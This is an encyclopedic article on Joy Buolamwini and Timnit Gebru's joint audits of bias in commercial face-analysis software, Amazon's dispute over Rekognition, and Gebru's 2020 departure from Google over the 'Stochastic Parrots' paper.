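# Joy Buolamwini's collaboration with and public support for Timnit Gebru

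## How Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru began working together

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru are computer scientists who study how artificial intelligence (AI) systems fail particular groups of people. Buolamwini founded the Algorithmic Justice League (AJL), a research and advocacy organisation, in 2016. Gebru co-founded Black in AI, a network of Black AI researchers, and later co-led Google's Ethical AI team. In February 2018 they published *Gender Shades*, their best-known joint work, which tested three companies' face-analysis software. Buolamwini also publicly supported Gebru when Gebru's time at Google ended in December 2020. They had started working together years earlier, when Buolamwini was a master's student and Gebru was finishing a doctorate on a different subject.

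### Before they met

Buolamwini arrived at the MIT Media Lab with a computer science degree from Georgia Tech and a master's from Oxford. One of her art projects there, the Aspire Mirror, had to find a viewer's face in a mirror before it could display an animal or an admired person. The software had trouble finding her face but worked flawlessly when she put on a white mask, as she recalls in the Ford Foundation's *Fighting the “coded gaze”*.

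Other accounts differ. Metz (2021), in *Who Is Making Sure the A.I. Machines Aren’t Racist?*, dates the episode to October 2016 and says Buolamwini grabbed a Halloween mask off her desk while struggling with a class project. MIT News' *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems* traces her interest to another installation, Upbeat Walls, which worked so poorly for darker-skinned users that a lighter-skinned teammate had to demonstrate it. The October date is also a little late, because Buolamwini (2017) says in her master's thesis, *Gender Shades*, that she first wrote in May 2016 about the "coded gaze", her term for bias that passes from the makers of technology into their products. There were probably several incidents, some of which merged in retelling.

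After giving a TED talk about the mask, Buolamwini ran her own profile photo through four face-analysis demos. Two found no face and two got her gender wrong. On MIT Media Lab's *Gender Shades* project page, she explains that she wanted to know whether her face was unusual or whether a larger group would show the same pattern. The mask story concerns face detection, which determines whether a picture contains a face. Her new question concerned gender classification, in which software labels a detected face male or female. Facial recognition, which matches a face to a known person, is a third task, but press coverage of her work has often used that name for all three.

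Gebru had trained as an electrical engineer and worked on audio circuitry at Apple before starting a Stanford doctorate in 2011. She joined the lab of Fei-Fei Li, whose ImageNet collection of labelled photographs had helped start the boom in image-recognition software. *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) describes the project that established her reputation there. Gebru and her collaborators had people identify the make and model of 70,000 cars in Google Street View images, trained a neural network on the results, and used it to identify 22 million cars across 200 American cities. She then compared the cars with census and crime figures. Areas with more pickup trucks had more white residents, those with more Buicks had more Black residents, and those with more vans had more crime.

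Gebru was growing uneasy about her result. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict reoffending, made more false predictions of reoffending about Black people than about white people. (The company behind COMPAS disputed the analysis.) Gebru began to wonder whether her own crime data reflected biased policing. Li had been urging her to combine her technical work with her interest in social justice. In *Confronting Our Reality*, a 2020 recording for The Radical AI Podcast, Gebru recalled resisting because she did not want colleagues to see her as a "black woman doing things about black women stuff". By the time she finished her thesis she had changed her mind, and its last chapter named algorithmic bias as a problem in most data-mining research, including her own.

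### How they met and who did what

Simonite writes that the two were introduced around this time, without saying by whom, and that Gebru began advising Buolamwini on publishing her results. In her 2017 acknowledgement, Buolamwini thanks Gebru for "bringing me into the world of computer vision" and for sharing her technical expertise. So Gebru was the more experienced of the two in computer vision, though the project was Buolamwini's.

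Buolamwini submitted her thesis in August 2017 as sole author, and it already contains the new set of test photographs, the skin-type labels and the error rates. It covers four classifiers, including an academic system that her joint paper with Gebru leaves out. On her website, Poet of Code, Buolamwini describes the thesis as the basis of two peer-reviewed publications. MIT Media Lab lists her as lead author and Gebru as co-author, with three other people in supporting roles: Helen Raynham, a dermatologist, as clinical expert; Deborah Raji, then a young engineer at an AI start-up, on data; and Ethan Zuckerman, Buolamwini's thesis supervisor, as adviser. Years later, interviewing Gebru on his podcast Reimagining the Internet, Zuckerman credited the paper to both women and said Buolamwini had worked on it as a master's student. Gebru did not correct him, though she had corrected him minutes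 earlier about how she left Google.

Besides giving advice, Gebru was one of three annotators, along with Buolamwini, who labelled the new photographs by gender and skin type. Raynham then made the final decision on skin types. It is less clear how much of the published argument and wording came from each woman.

Accounts also disagree about where Gebru was working at the time. The Gradient's *The Far-Reaching Impact of Dr. Timnit Gebru* says she partnered with Buolamwini while a postdoctoral researcher at Microsoft. MIT News says she was still at Stanford when they did the work and had moved to Microsoft by the time it was published. The dates favour MIT News, since the tests took place in April and May 2017 and Gebru joined Microsoft that summer.

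### What Gender Shades tested and found

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) is an algorithmic audit, which is a test of a deployed system, usually by outsiders, that measures how often it makes errors on different groups of people. An auditor can do this without seeing the code, by giving the product cases with known answers and counting the mistakes for each group, provided that the cases include enough people from each. Buolamwini and Gebru found that existing collections did not include enough people from every group. In IJB-A, a US government benchmark, 79.6% of the people had lighter skin and only 4.4% were darker-skinned women. They therefore used official portraits of 1,270 parliamentarians from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries with many women in parliament and, between them, a wide range of skin tones. They graded skin on the six-point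 Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to judge the risk of skin cancer, and counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. Then they ran the portraits through gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese company.

| Faces misclassified (%) | All | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
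| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

A company would normally advertise the figure in the first column, and an accuracy of 88 to 94% sounds usable. Face++ misclassified 21.3% of all women and 16.5% of all darker-skinned people, but nearly all its errors on darker-skinned people were on women. It was almost perfect on darker-skinned men, and slightly better on them than on lighter-skinned men. This pattern is visible only when the results are split by both gender and skin type. Across the three products, darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the faces and between 61% and 72% of the errors. Buolamwini took the idea of combining the categories from the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who coined "intersectionality" for discrimination that neither race nor gender captures alone.

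Several of the African portraits were lower-quality photographs, which could have skewed the results. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the analysis on the South African portraits alone, which were consistent in quality and varied in skin tone. The pattern held, and all of Microsoft's errors in that group involved darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru did not conclude that skin colour itself caused the errors, because it may correlate with face shapes or styles of dress and hair that the companies' training photographs lacked. Later citations tend to omit that the audit used the products' own male and female labels, applied to how people looked, and that it did not test facial recognition, which they left to future work.

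### What became of the products

These figures describe software from spring 2017, and none of it is still sold in that form. Buolamwini sent her results to all three companies on 22 December 2017. IBM thanked her and said a more accurate version was weeks away. Ruchir Puri, the chief architect of IBM's Watson, told MIT News that his team had been working on the new model for eight or nine months. He said it was not specifically a response to her paper, though IBM had checked it against her questions. Face++ had not replied by 6 February 2018.

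Microsoft announced its fix that June (Corbett and Vanian, 2018, *Microsoft Improves Biased Facial Recognition Technology*). The company estimated that errors on darker-skinned men and women fell by a factor of up to 20 (MediaPost, *Microsoft's Facial Recognition Improves Across Genders, Skin Tones*). In January 2019, a follow-up audit by Buolamwini and Raji found that all three firms had changed their tools to reduce the bias, according to Quartz's *Why IBM abandoned its facial recognition program* (2020).

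The two American companies later went beyond repairs. IBM gave up facial recognition altogether in June 2020, during nationwide protests over policing, and Quartz traces the decision partly to *Gender Shades*. Microsoft took the narrower step of closing certain features of its face-analysis service to new customers in June 2022 and letting existing customers keep them for up to a year, as The New York Times reported in *Microsoft Plans to Eliminate Face Analysis Tools in Push for ‘Responsible A.I.’* (2022). The Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades* notes that gender classification was among these features. The case for the audit's influence is strongest for the 2018 and 2019 repairs, which came soon after it and concerned the errors it had measured. The audit was one pressure among several behind IBM's exit and Microsoft's removal of features.

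### An audit of her own employer

"Gender Shades" lists Gebru's affiliation as Microsoft Research in New York. The paper reported that her employer's facial analysis software misclassified the gender of about one in five darker-skinned women.

Simonite reports that Gebru gave her bosses at Microsoft little warning that the company was in the study. The only repercussion was that a product manager questioned her about it. Nobody asked her to withdraw the paper or take her name off it, and the lab even promoted a New York Times article about the findings on its homepage, with her photograph. Simonite calls the public statements from Microsoft and IBM contrite, which seems generous to Microsoft. Microsoft's statement on the project page describes steps already taken and further investment, but does not mention the results.

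That makes Microsoft the natural comparison for Google, where managers demanded that of another paper in 2020. Gebru criticised a large employer's technology twice, with opposite outcomes, so such companies do not always punish this kind of work. But the comparison is imperfect, because Gebru had helped with the *Gender Shades* tests before Microsoft hired her, and Microsoft kept its research division fairly separate from the business to give its researchers freedom. The flaw was also easy to admit because it affected one feature of one cloud service, and Microsoft could present it as an industry-wide shortage of varied training data and fix it within months. An employer that tolerates such a finding might not tolerate criticism of a technology central to its plans.

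### The Algorithmic Justice League and Black in AI

By then each woman also had her own organisation. Buolamwini set up AJL alongside her thesis research. Her May 2016 article had called for an "Inclusive Code" movement, and hearing the mathematician Cathy O'Neil speak about her book *Weapons of Math Destruction* prompted her to build one. In the thesis, Buolamwini sets out a programme for AJL that includes talks, films and exhibitions about biased software, tools for detecting the bias, and better benchmarks for reducing it. *Gender Shades* provided AJL's research, and much of its audience came from the TED talk, which had more than 750,000 views by August 2017.

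Black in AI began after Gebru counted six other Black people at the field's main conference, in Barcelona in 2016. Metz puts the total attendance at more than 5,500 and Simonite at 8,500. Back home, she wrote on Facebook that she was "not worried about machines taking over the world" but about groupthink, insularity and arrogance among the people building them. An email list and a private Facebook group for Black researchers grew into a workshop at the next year's conference, in Long Beach in December 2017, which more than 500 people attended, according to The Gradient. The workshop offered technical talks, mentors and recruiters, and used corporate sponsorship to pay for travel grants, according to Dorsey (2020), in *These Black Women Are Fighting For Justice*.

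AJL challenged biased products, while Black in AI sought to change the make-up of the profession, but some people were involved in both. Raji, who had checked references for Buolamwini's thesis, was close to giving up on AI when Gebru saw her in the conference lobby and invited her to the Black in AI workshop. Raji changed her flight to attend, and left thinking that she could work in the field after all.

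At the same event, two senior Google researchers, Jeff Dean and Samy Bengio, asked Gebru what she did and said she should work at Google, she told MIT Technology Review in 2020. She had not been planning to, but she wanted to return to the San Francisco Bay Area and thought she could help with the office Google was opening in Accra, Ghana. Other women who had worked in Google's AI lab warned her that it was hostile to women and people of color. She hesitated until Margaret Mitchell, who had founded the company's Ethical AI team, offered to lead it with her. Gebru started in September 2018.

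## Their joint work and shared account of AI harms, 2018 to 2020

In the summer before Gebru joined Google, Buolamwini repeated the *Gender Shades* tests with Deborah Raji, who had worked on the first audit's data. Raji was an engineering student at the University of Toronto and interned at the MIT Media Lab that summer, according to Do (2019). Their results led to a public dispute with Amazon, in which Gebru sided with them.

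### The follow-up audit and Amazon's objections

Raji and Buolamwini wanted to know whether naming companies publicly had led them to fix their products. In August 2018 they ran the same parliamentary portraits through the then-current Microsoft, IBM and Face++ classifiers. They also tested classifiers from Kairos and Amazon, which *Gender Shades* had not named. Kairos was a small firm whose founder had responded publicly to the 2018 findings, and Amazon was selling its Rekognition software to police.

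*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) reported that all three of the original companies had released new versions within seven months. Error rates fell most for darker-skinned women, by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points depending on the company. Microsoft cut the gap in error rates between its best and worst groups from 20.8 points to 1.5, and Face++ from 33.7 to 3.6, but IBM only from 34.4 to 16.7. Amazon misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and no lighter-skinned men, roughly matching IBM's and Face++'s results from 2017. Kairos misclassified 22.5% of darker-skinned women.

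This is consistent with public naming working, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos on these portraits in 2017, so they may have been improving too.

Amazon rejected the findings. Matt Wood, who managed artificial intelligence at its cloud division, called the paper "misleading" in a post excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Thoughts on recent research paper and associated article on Amazon Rekognition*. He mainly objected that facial analysis and facial recognition are separate tools, so errors in labelling gender do not show how well the software matches faces. He had a point about the wording, since the auditors had referred to "facial recognition products" after testing only gender classification.

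Buolamwini answered that any system that analyses faces needs testing for bias, and that even an accurate one can be used for mass surveillance, according to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*. Later in 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, tested 189 face-matching algorithms and found false matches 10 to 100 times more often for Asian and African-American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. The industry's bias problem therefore extended to face matching, although Rekognition's errors in classifying gender could not have shown how large its matching errors were.

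Amazon also objected to the audit's settings. Face software attaches a confidence score to each answer, and the customer decides how high the score must be before acting on it. Amazon told police to use a threshold of 99%, whereas the auditors had accepted whichever gender label scored higher. The threshold can greatly affect the measured error rate. Raji and Buolamwini measured an error rate of 17% on darker-skinned women for IBM's new classifier, whereas IBM had reported about 3.5% because it counted only answers above 99% confidence. But a recommended threshold protects people only if customers use it, and the Washington County Sheriff's Office in Oregon, which used Rekognition, told Gizmodo that it did not set one.

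Amazon's last complaint was that the auditors had tested an outdated version of Rekognition, which Amazon had improved in November 2018, according to Computerworld's *Google, Facebook, Microsoft AI experts slam Amazon’s Rekognition*. This is plausible, since a test in October 2019, on different photographs, found Rekognition almost perfect at gender classification. But the August 2018 figures still describe the product Amazon was selling that summer.

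In *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*, Buolamwini (2019) told the House science committee in June that Wood and Michael Punke, Amazon's head of global public policy, had made "verifiably false claims", including that she had not published her methodology. Her methodology had been public since her 2017 thesis, and researchers at IBM and Microsoft had used the published guidelines to build comparable test sets.

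### Gebru's part in the open letter

In April 2019 a group of AI researchers published an open letter that defended the audit against Wood and Punke and called on Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to police. The first 26 signers included Anima Anandkumar, a former principal scientist at Amazon's cloud division, according to Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition*. Metz and Singer's *AI experts question Amazon’s facial-recognition technology* reported that others worked at Google, Facebook and Microsoft. The best known was Yoshua Bengio, who had just won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The signers also warned of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answers too much.

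VentureBeat's *Prominent AI researchers call on Amazon to stop selling Rekognition facial analysis* names Gebru among the signers of the letter. In *Race and Gender*, a chapter for an Oxford handbook on AI ethics, Gebru (2019) writes that she and Margaret Mitchell, her co-lead at Google, wrote the first version, and that the number of signers reached 78. Her authorship rests on her own account, but she gave it within months, when the 77 other signers could have objected. She describes two Black women exposing the problems in Amazon's products while "a third assembled a coalition of AI experts to reinforce their message".

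Gebru organised public support for Buolamwini about twenty months before Buolamwini did the same for her. The risks were different, because Google competed with Amazon in cloud computing and had little reason to object to the letter. Buolamwini told Congress about the letter that June, but in that passage she named only Bengio, whom she called one of its authors.

Amazon kept selling Rekognition to police for another year. In June 2020, during the protests over policing, it paused police use for at least a year. The protests were probably the more immediate cause.

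### What Saving Face says about audits

Lawmakers had meanwhile begun to treat audits as possible proof of safety, and several proposals would have made approval of face software depend on its results on *Gender Shades* or NIST's benchmarks. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) argued against this. Raji and Buolamwini wrote the paper with Gebru, Mitchell, Joonseok Lee and Emily Denton, who all worked at Google. It does not list individual contributions, so it is stronger evidence that Buolamwini and Gebru both endorsed its positions than of how closely they worked together.

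The six built a new audit and used it to show what audits miss. Their test set, CelebSET, contained 20 photographs each of 80 celebrities, divided equally among darker- and lighter-skinned men and women. In October 2019 they used it to test products from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai, which no earlier audit had covered.

| Accuracy gap between best and worst group (percentage points) | Gender | Age | Celebrity's name | Smile | Face detection |
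| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 0.25 | 29.47 | 3.90 | 8.02 | 4.25 |
| Amazon | 0.50 | 29.10 | 6.71 | 9.75 | 0.75 |
| Clarifai | 19.10 | 11.21 | 10.50 | 3.00 | 0.50 |

Companies may fix only what an auditor has tested. Microsoft and Amazon, which earlier audits had named for their gaps in gender classification, had almost closed them, while Clarifai's gap was still about as large as Microsoft's had been in 2017. On age, Microsoft and Amazon were about 29 percentage points less accurate for darker-skinned women than for their best group. Raji and colleagues say only that this "may imply" a selective response. That caution seems about right, since they studied three companies and had no earlier age figures. Audits by skin type and gender can also miss other groups entirely, such as the transgender drivers whom Uber's face checks had locked out of their accounts.

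Error rates do not show how a company built its product. Tax authorities in Australia and Malaysia got better compliance by examining firms' internal procedures as well as their documents, and the six researchers wanted something similar for AI. They looked at which celebrities the software could name, since a company had decided who counted as a celebrity before anyone measured accuracy. Among those whose ethnicity they could find, Clarifai's list was 74.5% white and 8.2% Black, and Microsoft's was 37.3% white and 21.1% Black. Amazon did not publish its list.

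A fair test needs many faces from groups that existing collections underrepresent, so people in those groups give up more privacy. IBM responded to *Gender Shades* with Diversity in Faces, a collection of Flickr photographs assembled without the subjects' consent. CelebSET had a milder form of this problem. The celebrities had not consented either, and the researchers had no practical way to ask them. Black celebrities were so scarce in the source collection that balancing the groups required using a larger share of their photographs. The paper says a Black person's photograph was twice as likely to be included as a white person's, but its counts, 29,613 against 338,896, seem to imply a factor closer to eleven.

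*Gender Shades* drew on Crenshaw's work on intersectionality, but sorting people into four groups captures little of how power shapes their lives. It can also hide other differences, such as age. CelebSET's lighter-skinned women averaged 32 years old and its darker-skinned men averaged 41, so a company could raise its score for darker-skinned men by improving only on the older ones. The uneven ages also weaken Microsoft's result on age, because its best group was younger on average than its worst. They are less likely to explain Amazon's result, because its best and worst groups averaged 39 and 37.

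Publishing the method and naming the companies make an audit effective, but they also help companies evade the next one. For example, anyone could train software on CelebSET's photographs because the source collection was public. Companies can also make testing harder. IBM removed facial recognition from its public service in September 2019, and Kairos put its product behind an expensive paywall, though business customers might have continued using both.

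Raji and colleagues, including Buolamwini and Gebru, concluded that a bad result can justify stopping a product but a good one cannot justify deploying it. They called their benchmark "a very low bar not to be caught tripping over". Their conclusion limited what anyone could claim from Buolamwini and Gebru's best-known method.

### Who builds AI and who pays for its errors

In 2019, Gebru set out her wider views in a handbook chapter, and Buolamwini set out hers in testimony to two House committees. Shalini Kantayya's documentary *Coded Bias* (2020) follows Buolamwini from her experience with the white mask to her testimony in Congress. Gebru and other researchers also appear in the film.

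Buolamwini and Gebru drew on each other's work. Gebru explains that the two, "a duo of darker and lighter skinned Black women", had sorted faces by skin type because the meaning of race changes with time and place. She also credits Buolamwini with the phrase "undersampled majority" for the many people whom makers of technology leave out. Buolamwini recommended to Congress "Datasheets for Datasets", a proposal by Gebru and colleagues for documenting how a dataset was made.

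Buolamwini and Gebru both began their account of AI harms with the people who build the systems, the source of what Buolamwini called the "coded gaze". In June 2019 Buolamwini told Congress what employees at various companies had said to her after *Gender Shades*. At some companies, junior staff had noticed bias and senior managers had ignored it. One head of quality assurance regretted not testing on darker-skinned faces, which would have taken more effort than was needed to sell the product. At other companies, homogeneous teams had never thought to check skin type. A few had executives of colour who were working on the problem, but their products were still biased because they relied on biased models and data. Buolamwini concluded that diverse hiring was necessary but not enough.

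Gebru put more emphasis on the people who build the technology. "Who creates the technology determines whose values are embedded in it," she wrote, and she questioned, without giving data, whether a less male, less heterosexual industry would have developed gender classifiers. Buolamwini's last group of companies suggests that changing the staff might achieve less than Gebru implied. Gebru's account of hiring software is more convincing because it includes a mechanism. If women do badly at a company that treats them badly, software trained on its records will favor men, and the next set of records will come from the men it selects.

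Buolamwini used Facebook's DeepFace to illustrate the problem of unrepresentative data. In 2014 it scored 97.35% on the standard face recognition benchmark, which researchers welcomed as a breakthrough. But the benchmark was about 78% male and 84% white, so the score showed little about how well the system worked on anyone else. Gebru found the same fault in medicine, where by 2009 fewer than 1% of several hundred genome investigations had included Africans. Neither thought collecting more data would be enough. Buolamwini warned that companies would take it from people with the weakest legal protection, particularly in the Global South. Gebru criticised "parachute research", in which scientists take what they need from a marginalised community and leave, and accused much of AI ethics of moving towards the same practice.

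Both also distrusted corporate funding for AI fairness research. Soon after attacking the audit, Amazon agreed to fund such research jointly with the National Science Foundation, a US government agency. Gebru called this part of a "capture and neutralize" strategy. Buolamwini said it made her less inclined to apply to the agency for fairness research funding.

Buolamwini calls people harmed by algorithmic systems the "excoded". She gave several examples in her May testimony to the House oversight committee, *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* (2019). Facial recognition software had misidentified Amara Majeed, a student at Brown University, as a suspect in that year's Easter bombings in Sri Lanka, and she received death threats. A police force in Wales had reported a false-positive rate of 91%. Buolamwini's June testimony also described the "exclusion overhead", the extra time and effort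 that a system demands of people it does not fit. One transgender driver said Uber had asked for more than 100 identity checks in 18 months before suspending the account.

Gebru made a different argument, that equal error rates can cause unequal harm. Google Photos had labelled a Black couple as gorillas. According to Gebru, it had mistaken white people for whales just as often, but that comparison had no history of use as racist abuse. In another case, Facebook's software translated a Palestinian man's "good morning" as "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police arrested him. A similar mistake in French would probably not have led to an arrest, because the police were not watching French speakers in the same way. An audit that only counts errors would not detect these differences in harm.

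### When accuracy is not enough

An accurate tool can also be more dangerous than an inaccurate one. Buolamwini cited a report that IBM had used New York police footage to develop video searches by skin tone. Making such searches more accurate would make racial profiling easier. She writes on the *Actionable Auditing* project page that threats to privacy and civil liberties do not diminish "even as accuracy disparities decrease". Press accounts of her work, by contrast, usually presented the problem as software that did not recognise Black women well enough.

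Buolamwini and Gebru differed in what they asked for. In May 2019 Buolamwini called on Congress to halt police adoption of facial recognition "unless and until" it had rules in place, which left room for later approval. She wanted those rules to cover facial analysis too. Gebru argued that some tools should not exist no matter how accurate they become, and her main example was gender classification, the task she and Buolamwini had audited. She wrote that the software can misgender transgender people or expose them in public, and that one of its most common uses is targeted advertising. Buolamwini described similar harms, and *Saving Face*, which both women co-authored, states that gender classification does harm whether its answers are right or wrong. Their audiences may explain some of the difference, since Buolamwini was addressing a congressional committee that could act on a moratorium,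 while Gebru was writing for readers of an academic handbook.

After an earlier test of Rekognition by the American Civil Liberties Union, Amazon responded that life would be much worse if society outlawed every new technology that someone might abuse. That is a reasonable reply to worries about misuse, but it does not address Gebru's objection to the technology's intended use. A classifier that offers only "male" and "female" cannot correctly label a non-binary person, however good its training data.

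## Gebru's exit from Google and Buolamwini's response

Gebru worked at Google for a little over two years. She and Margaret Mitchell expanded the Ethical AI team to about a dozen people. Simonite reports that the team helped persuade Google to limit its face recognition service to identifying public figures for vetted media customers, while Amazon and Microsoft sold theirs for almost any use. Gebru and Mitchell also argued repeatedly with managers over how Google treated women and Black employees. The dispute that ended Gebru's job began with a paper about language.

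### The "Stochastic Parrots" paper

A large language model is a system trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Google was using one, BERT, in its search engine by late 2019, and OpenAI released the much larger GPT-3 in June 2020. BERT was trained on 3.3 billion words and GPT-3 on almost half a trillion, mostly taken from the web.

In September 2020 Gebru and Mitchell learned that 40 Google employees had met to discuss the future of this technology without anyone from their team. That month Gebru asked Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, whether she had written about its ethical problems. Bender had not, so the two decided to write something with Mitchell, three other Google researchers and a graduate student.

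"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" draws on earlier studies of the energy used to train language models and of the biases hidden in collections of text too large for anyone to check. It contains no new experiments. The title compares a language model to a parrot, which can repeat offensive words without knowing what they imply. One academic who saw the submitted draft found it "middle of the road". Language models have since become far more capable. By 2026 they could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the paper is now mainly of historical interest as an account of the risks visible in 2020.

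Gebru had not hidden the project. She had told the communications department about it, and Jeff Dean, Google's head of research, wrote to her that autumn that he "would definitely learn from reading it".

### From the order to the exit

On Thursday 19 November, Gebru joined a video meeting with Megan Kacholia, a vice president in Google Research, with about two and a half hours' notice. Kacholia told her to withdraw the paper or remove the Google researchers' names by 27 November, the day after Thanksgiving. Gebru recalls Kacholia saying, without much explanation, that product leaders and others at the company had found the work unacceptable.

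On Thanksgiving Day, Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, read her a document listing the paper's faults, which he had been instructed to read to her but not to send. According to Gebru's notes, the document's unnamed authors found the paper too casual and too bleak, and maintained that Google had engineered its own uses of language models to avoid the problems the paper described. The next day, she sent a six-page reply asking how she could revise the paper. On Monday, Kacholia replied, asking her to confirm that she had withdrawn the paper or removed the names from it.

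Gebru sent two emails on Tuesday 1 December. In the first, she told Kacholia she would take her own name off the paper if Google explained who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future research. Otherwise, she would leave after taking time to make sure her team could cope.

The second email went to an internal mailing list, Google Brain Women and Allies, and appears in full in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. Gebru told the list about the order and accused the company of "silencing marginalized voices". She advised colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity, because nobody was accountable for acting on them, and to look for ways to pressure Google's leaders from outside.

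The following night, one of Gebru's staff messaged to ask whether she had resigned. Gebru then found an email from Kacholia rejecting her conditions and accepting her resignation. Kacholia added that Gebru's employment should end sooner than she had proposed, because parts of her email to the list were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager".

Gebru says Google fired her, and Google says she resigned, though they largely agree on what the emails contained. "Fired" seems the better word. Gebru had written that she would leave if Google refused her conditions, which gives Google's account some support, but she had offered to go at a later date. Google ended her employment at once and gave her conduct as the reason for the hurry, which an employer simply accepting a resignation has no need to do.

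### Dean's objections to the paper

Dean gave staff his account the next morning, in an email that Platformer also published. He wrote that Gebru had demanded the names of everyone consulted and their exact feedback, but he did not mention her offer to take her name off the paper. He also wrote that the paper had reached Google's reviewers a day before its deadline, although the company required two weeks, and that it "didn't meet our bar for publication".

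Criddle reports in *Thousands more back Dr Timnit Gebru over Google 'sacking'* that Gebru's team disputed the point about timing. The team said that just under half of all papers entered Google's approval process with a day's notice or less, and that 28 people had already seen this one for comment. Dean acknowledged that the paper had received approval before submission. If Google had a two-week rule, it clearly did not enforce it on everyone.

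He also objected to the paper's content. He wrote that it discussed the environmental impact of large models but left out later research on making them more efficient, and that it raised the problem of bias without covering recent work on reducing it. Bender told Criddle that there was surely more the paper could have cited, but that it already cited 128 works, far more than a conference paper normally does. She complained that her Google co-authors never got the chance to consider whether the missing work was relevant.

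Drafts often have gaps like these, and authors usually fill them in revision, as Gebru had asked to do. Reviewers for a leading conference on fairness and technology later accepted the paper, which makes the omissions an unconvincing reason for withdrawing it, even if Dean was right about them.

Simonite could not establish who decided to stop the paper, or why. Some people blamed Google's commercial interest in language models. Others suspected a turf war with the company's other "responsible AI" teams, which had closer ties to its products. Google told him that managers had held back their feedback partly because they feared Gebru would spread it around the company. Gebru was unsure too, and told MIT Technology Review she didn't think the outcome was "just about this paper".

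### Buolamwini's statement

Buolamwini took Gebru's side within two days, and Fortune (2020) printed her criticism of Google on 4 December. The BBC's *Timnit Gebru* quotes her most fully. She said Gebru "deserved more" from Google. "Ousting Timnit for having the audacity to demand research ...", she said, "severely undermines Google's credibility" as a supporter of rigorous work on AI ethics and algorithmic auditing. She added that "we owe her a debt of gratitude" for advancing the field of artificial intelligence and for advancing equality "with humility and grace".

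Buolamwini's wording supports Gebru's account on two disputed points. "Ousting" implies that Gebru did not resign. By "research integrity", Buolamwini means researchers' freedom to publish without interference from an employer whose products they criticise, which implies that Gebru lost her job over the paper rather than her email to the mailing list. Gebru blamed racism and sexism as well as censorship, but Buolamwini's quoted remarks criticise Google only on grounds of research integrity.

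The reference to auditing is a little surprising, because "Stochastic Parrots" surveyed existing research and did not test any Google product. Buolamwini was presumably thinking of the auditing work she and Gebru were known for. If Google would not let its staff publish a survey, it seemed even less likely to let them publish bad test results for one of its own services.

She also wrote an essay titled "Dr. Timnit Gebru, Joy Buolamwini, Deborah Raji — an Enduring Sisterhood of Face Queens" for the online publication OneZero that month. Raji, her co-author on the Amazon audit, defended Gebru on Twitter, writing that Gebru had "stuck her neck out for us".

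Signers of an open letter described Gebru's treatment as "unprecedented research censorship" and, like Buolamwini, framed the issue as one of "research integrity", according to Gizmodo. By 15 December, more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed the letter, MIT Technology Review reported. It is unclear whether Buolamwini signed it, as the BBC quoted her separately from the letter.

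### Did Google lose credibility?

Events supported Buolamwini on this narrower question. Part of Google's credibility had come from Gebru. Brookings' *If not AI ethicists like Timnit Gebru, who will hold Big Tech accountable?*, a commentary published the week after she left, credits her position with adding weight to Google's promises about responsible AI, and traces her reputation to her research with Buolamwini. In May 2021, Dean admitted in an interview that Google had taken a "reputational hit" among people interested in AI ethics.

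The organisers of the conference that had accepted "Stochastic Parrots" dropped Google as a sponsor. Luke Stark, who studies the social effects of AI at the University of Western Ontario, turned down a $60,000 Google grant. He had applied for it in December 2020, when he still thought the Ethical AI team was a good example of corporate research. VentureBeat reported that Rediet Abebe, who co-founded Black in AI with Gebru, also pledged to refuse Google's money.

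David Baker, a director at Google for 16 years, resigned over Gebru's treatment. Her former team asked for an apology, her reinstatement and Kacholia's removal from their chain of command. "We have lost trust in her as a leader," they wrote of Kacholia, according to Fortune (2020). They also asked to keep Bengio as their manager and to avoid a reorganisation. In February 2021 Google put their team and several others under a different executive, Marian Croak, and Bengio left for Apple that spring.

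### Can a company host critical research?

Neither Buolamwini nor Gebru said that tech companies can't do AI ethics research, and one dismissal could not have proved it. Gebru told MIT Technology Review that the lesson was not "that there should be no AI ethics research in tech companies". Microsoft had tolerated *Gender Shades*, and by Dean's count Google had approved dozens of earlier papers by Gebru and her co-authors.

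Some colleagues thought Gebru herself was the problem. A Google researcher who spoke to Simonite anonymously called her behaviour "very far outside the norm" and described an argument from the summer of 2020. After a man posted enthusiastically about a new text generator on an internal mailing list, Gebru warned that such systems could produce racist and sexist language. When others continued the discussion without mentioning her reply, she accused them of ignoring her. The researcher said such episodes led people to avoid her or certain technical topics. Gebru agreed that the argument got heated but thought it did some good because it forced people to notice how she and other women were treated.

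This may help explain why Google let her go so quickly, but not the order to withdraw the paper, which came twelve days before she sent either of her emails. Even colleagues who disapproved of her conduct thought Google had handled the matter clumsily.

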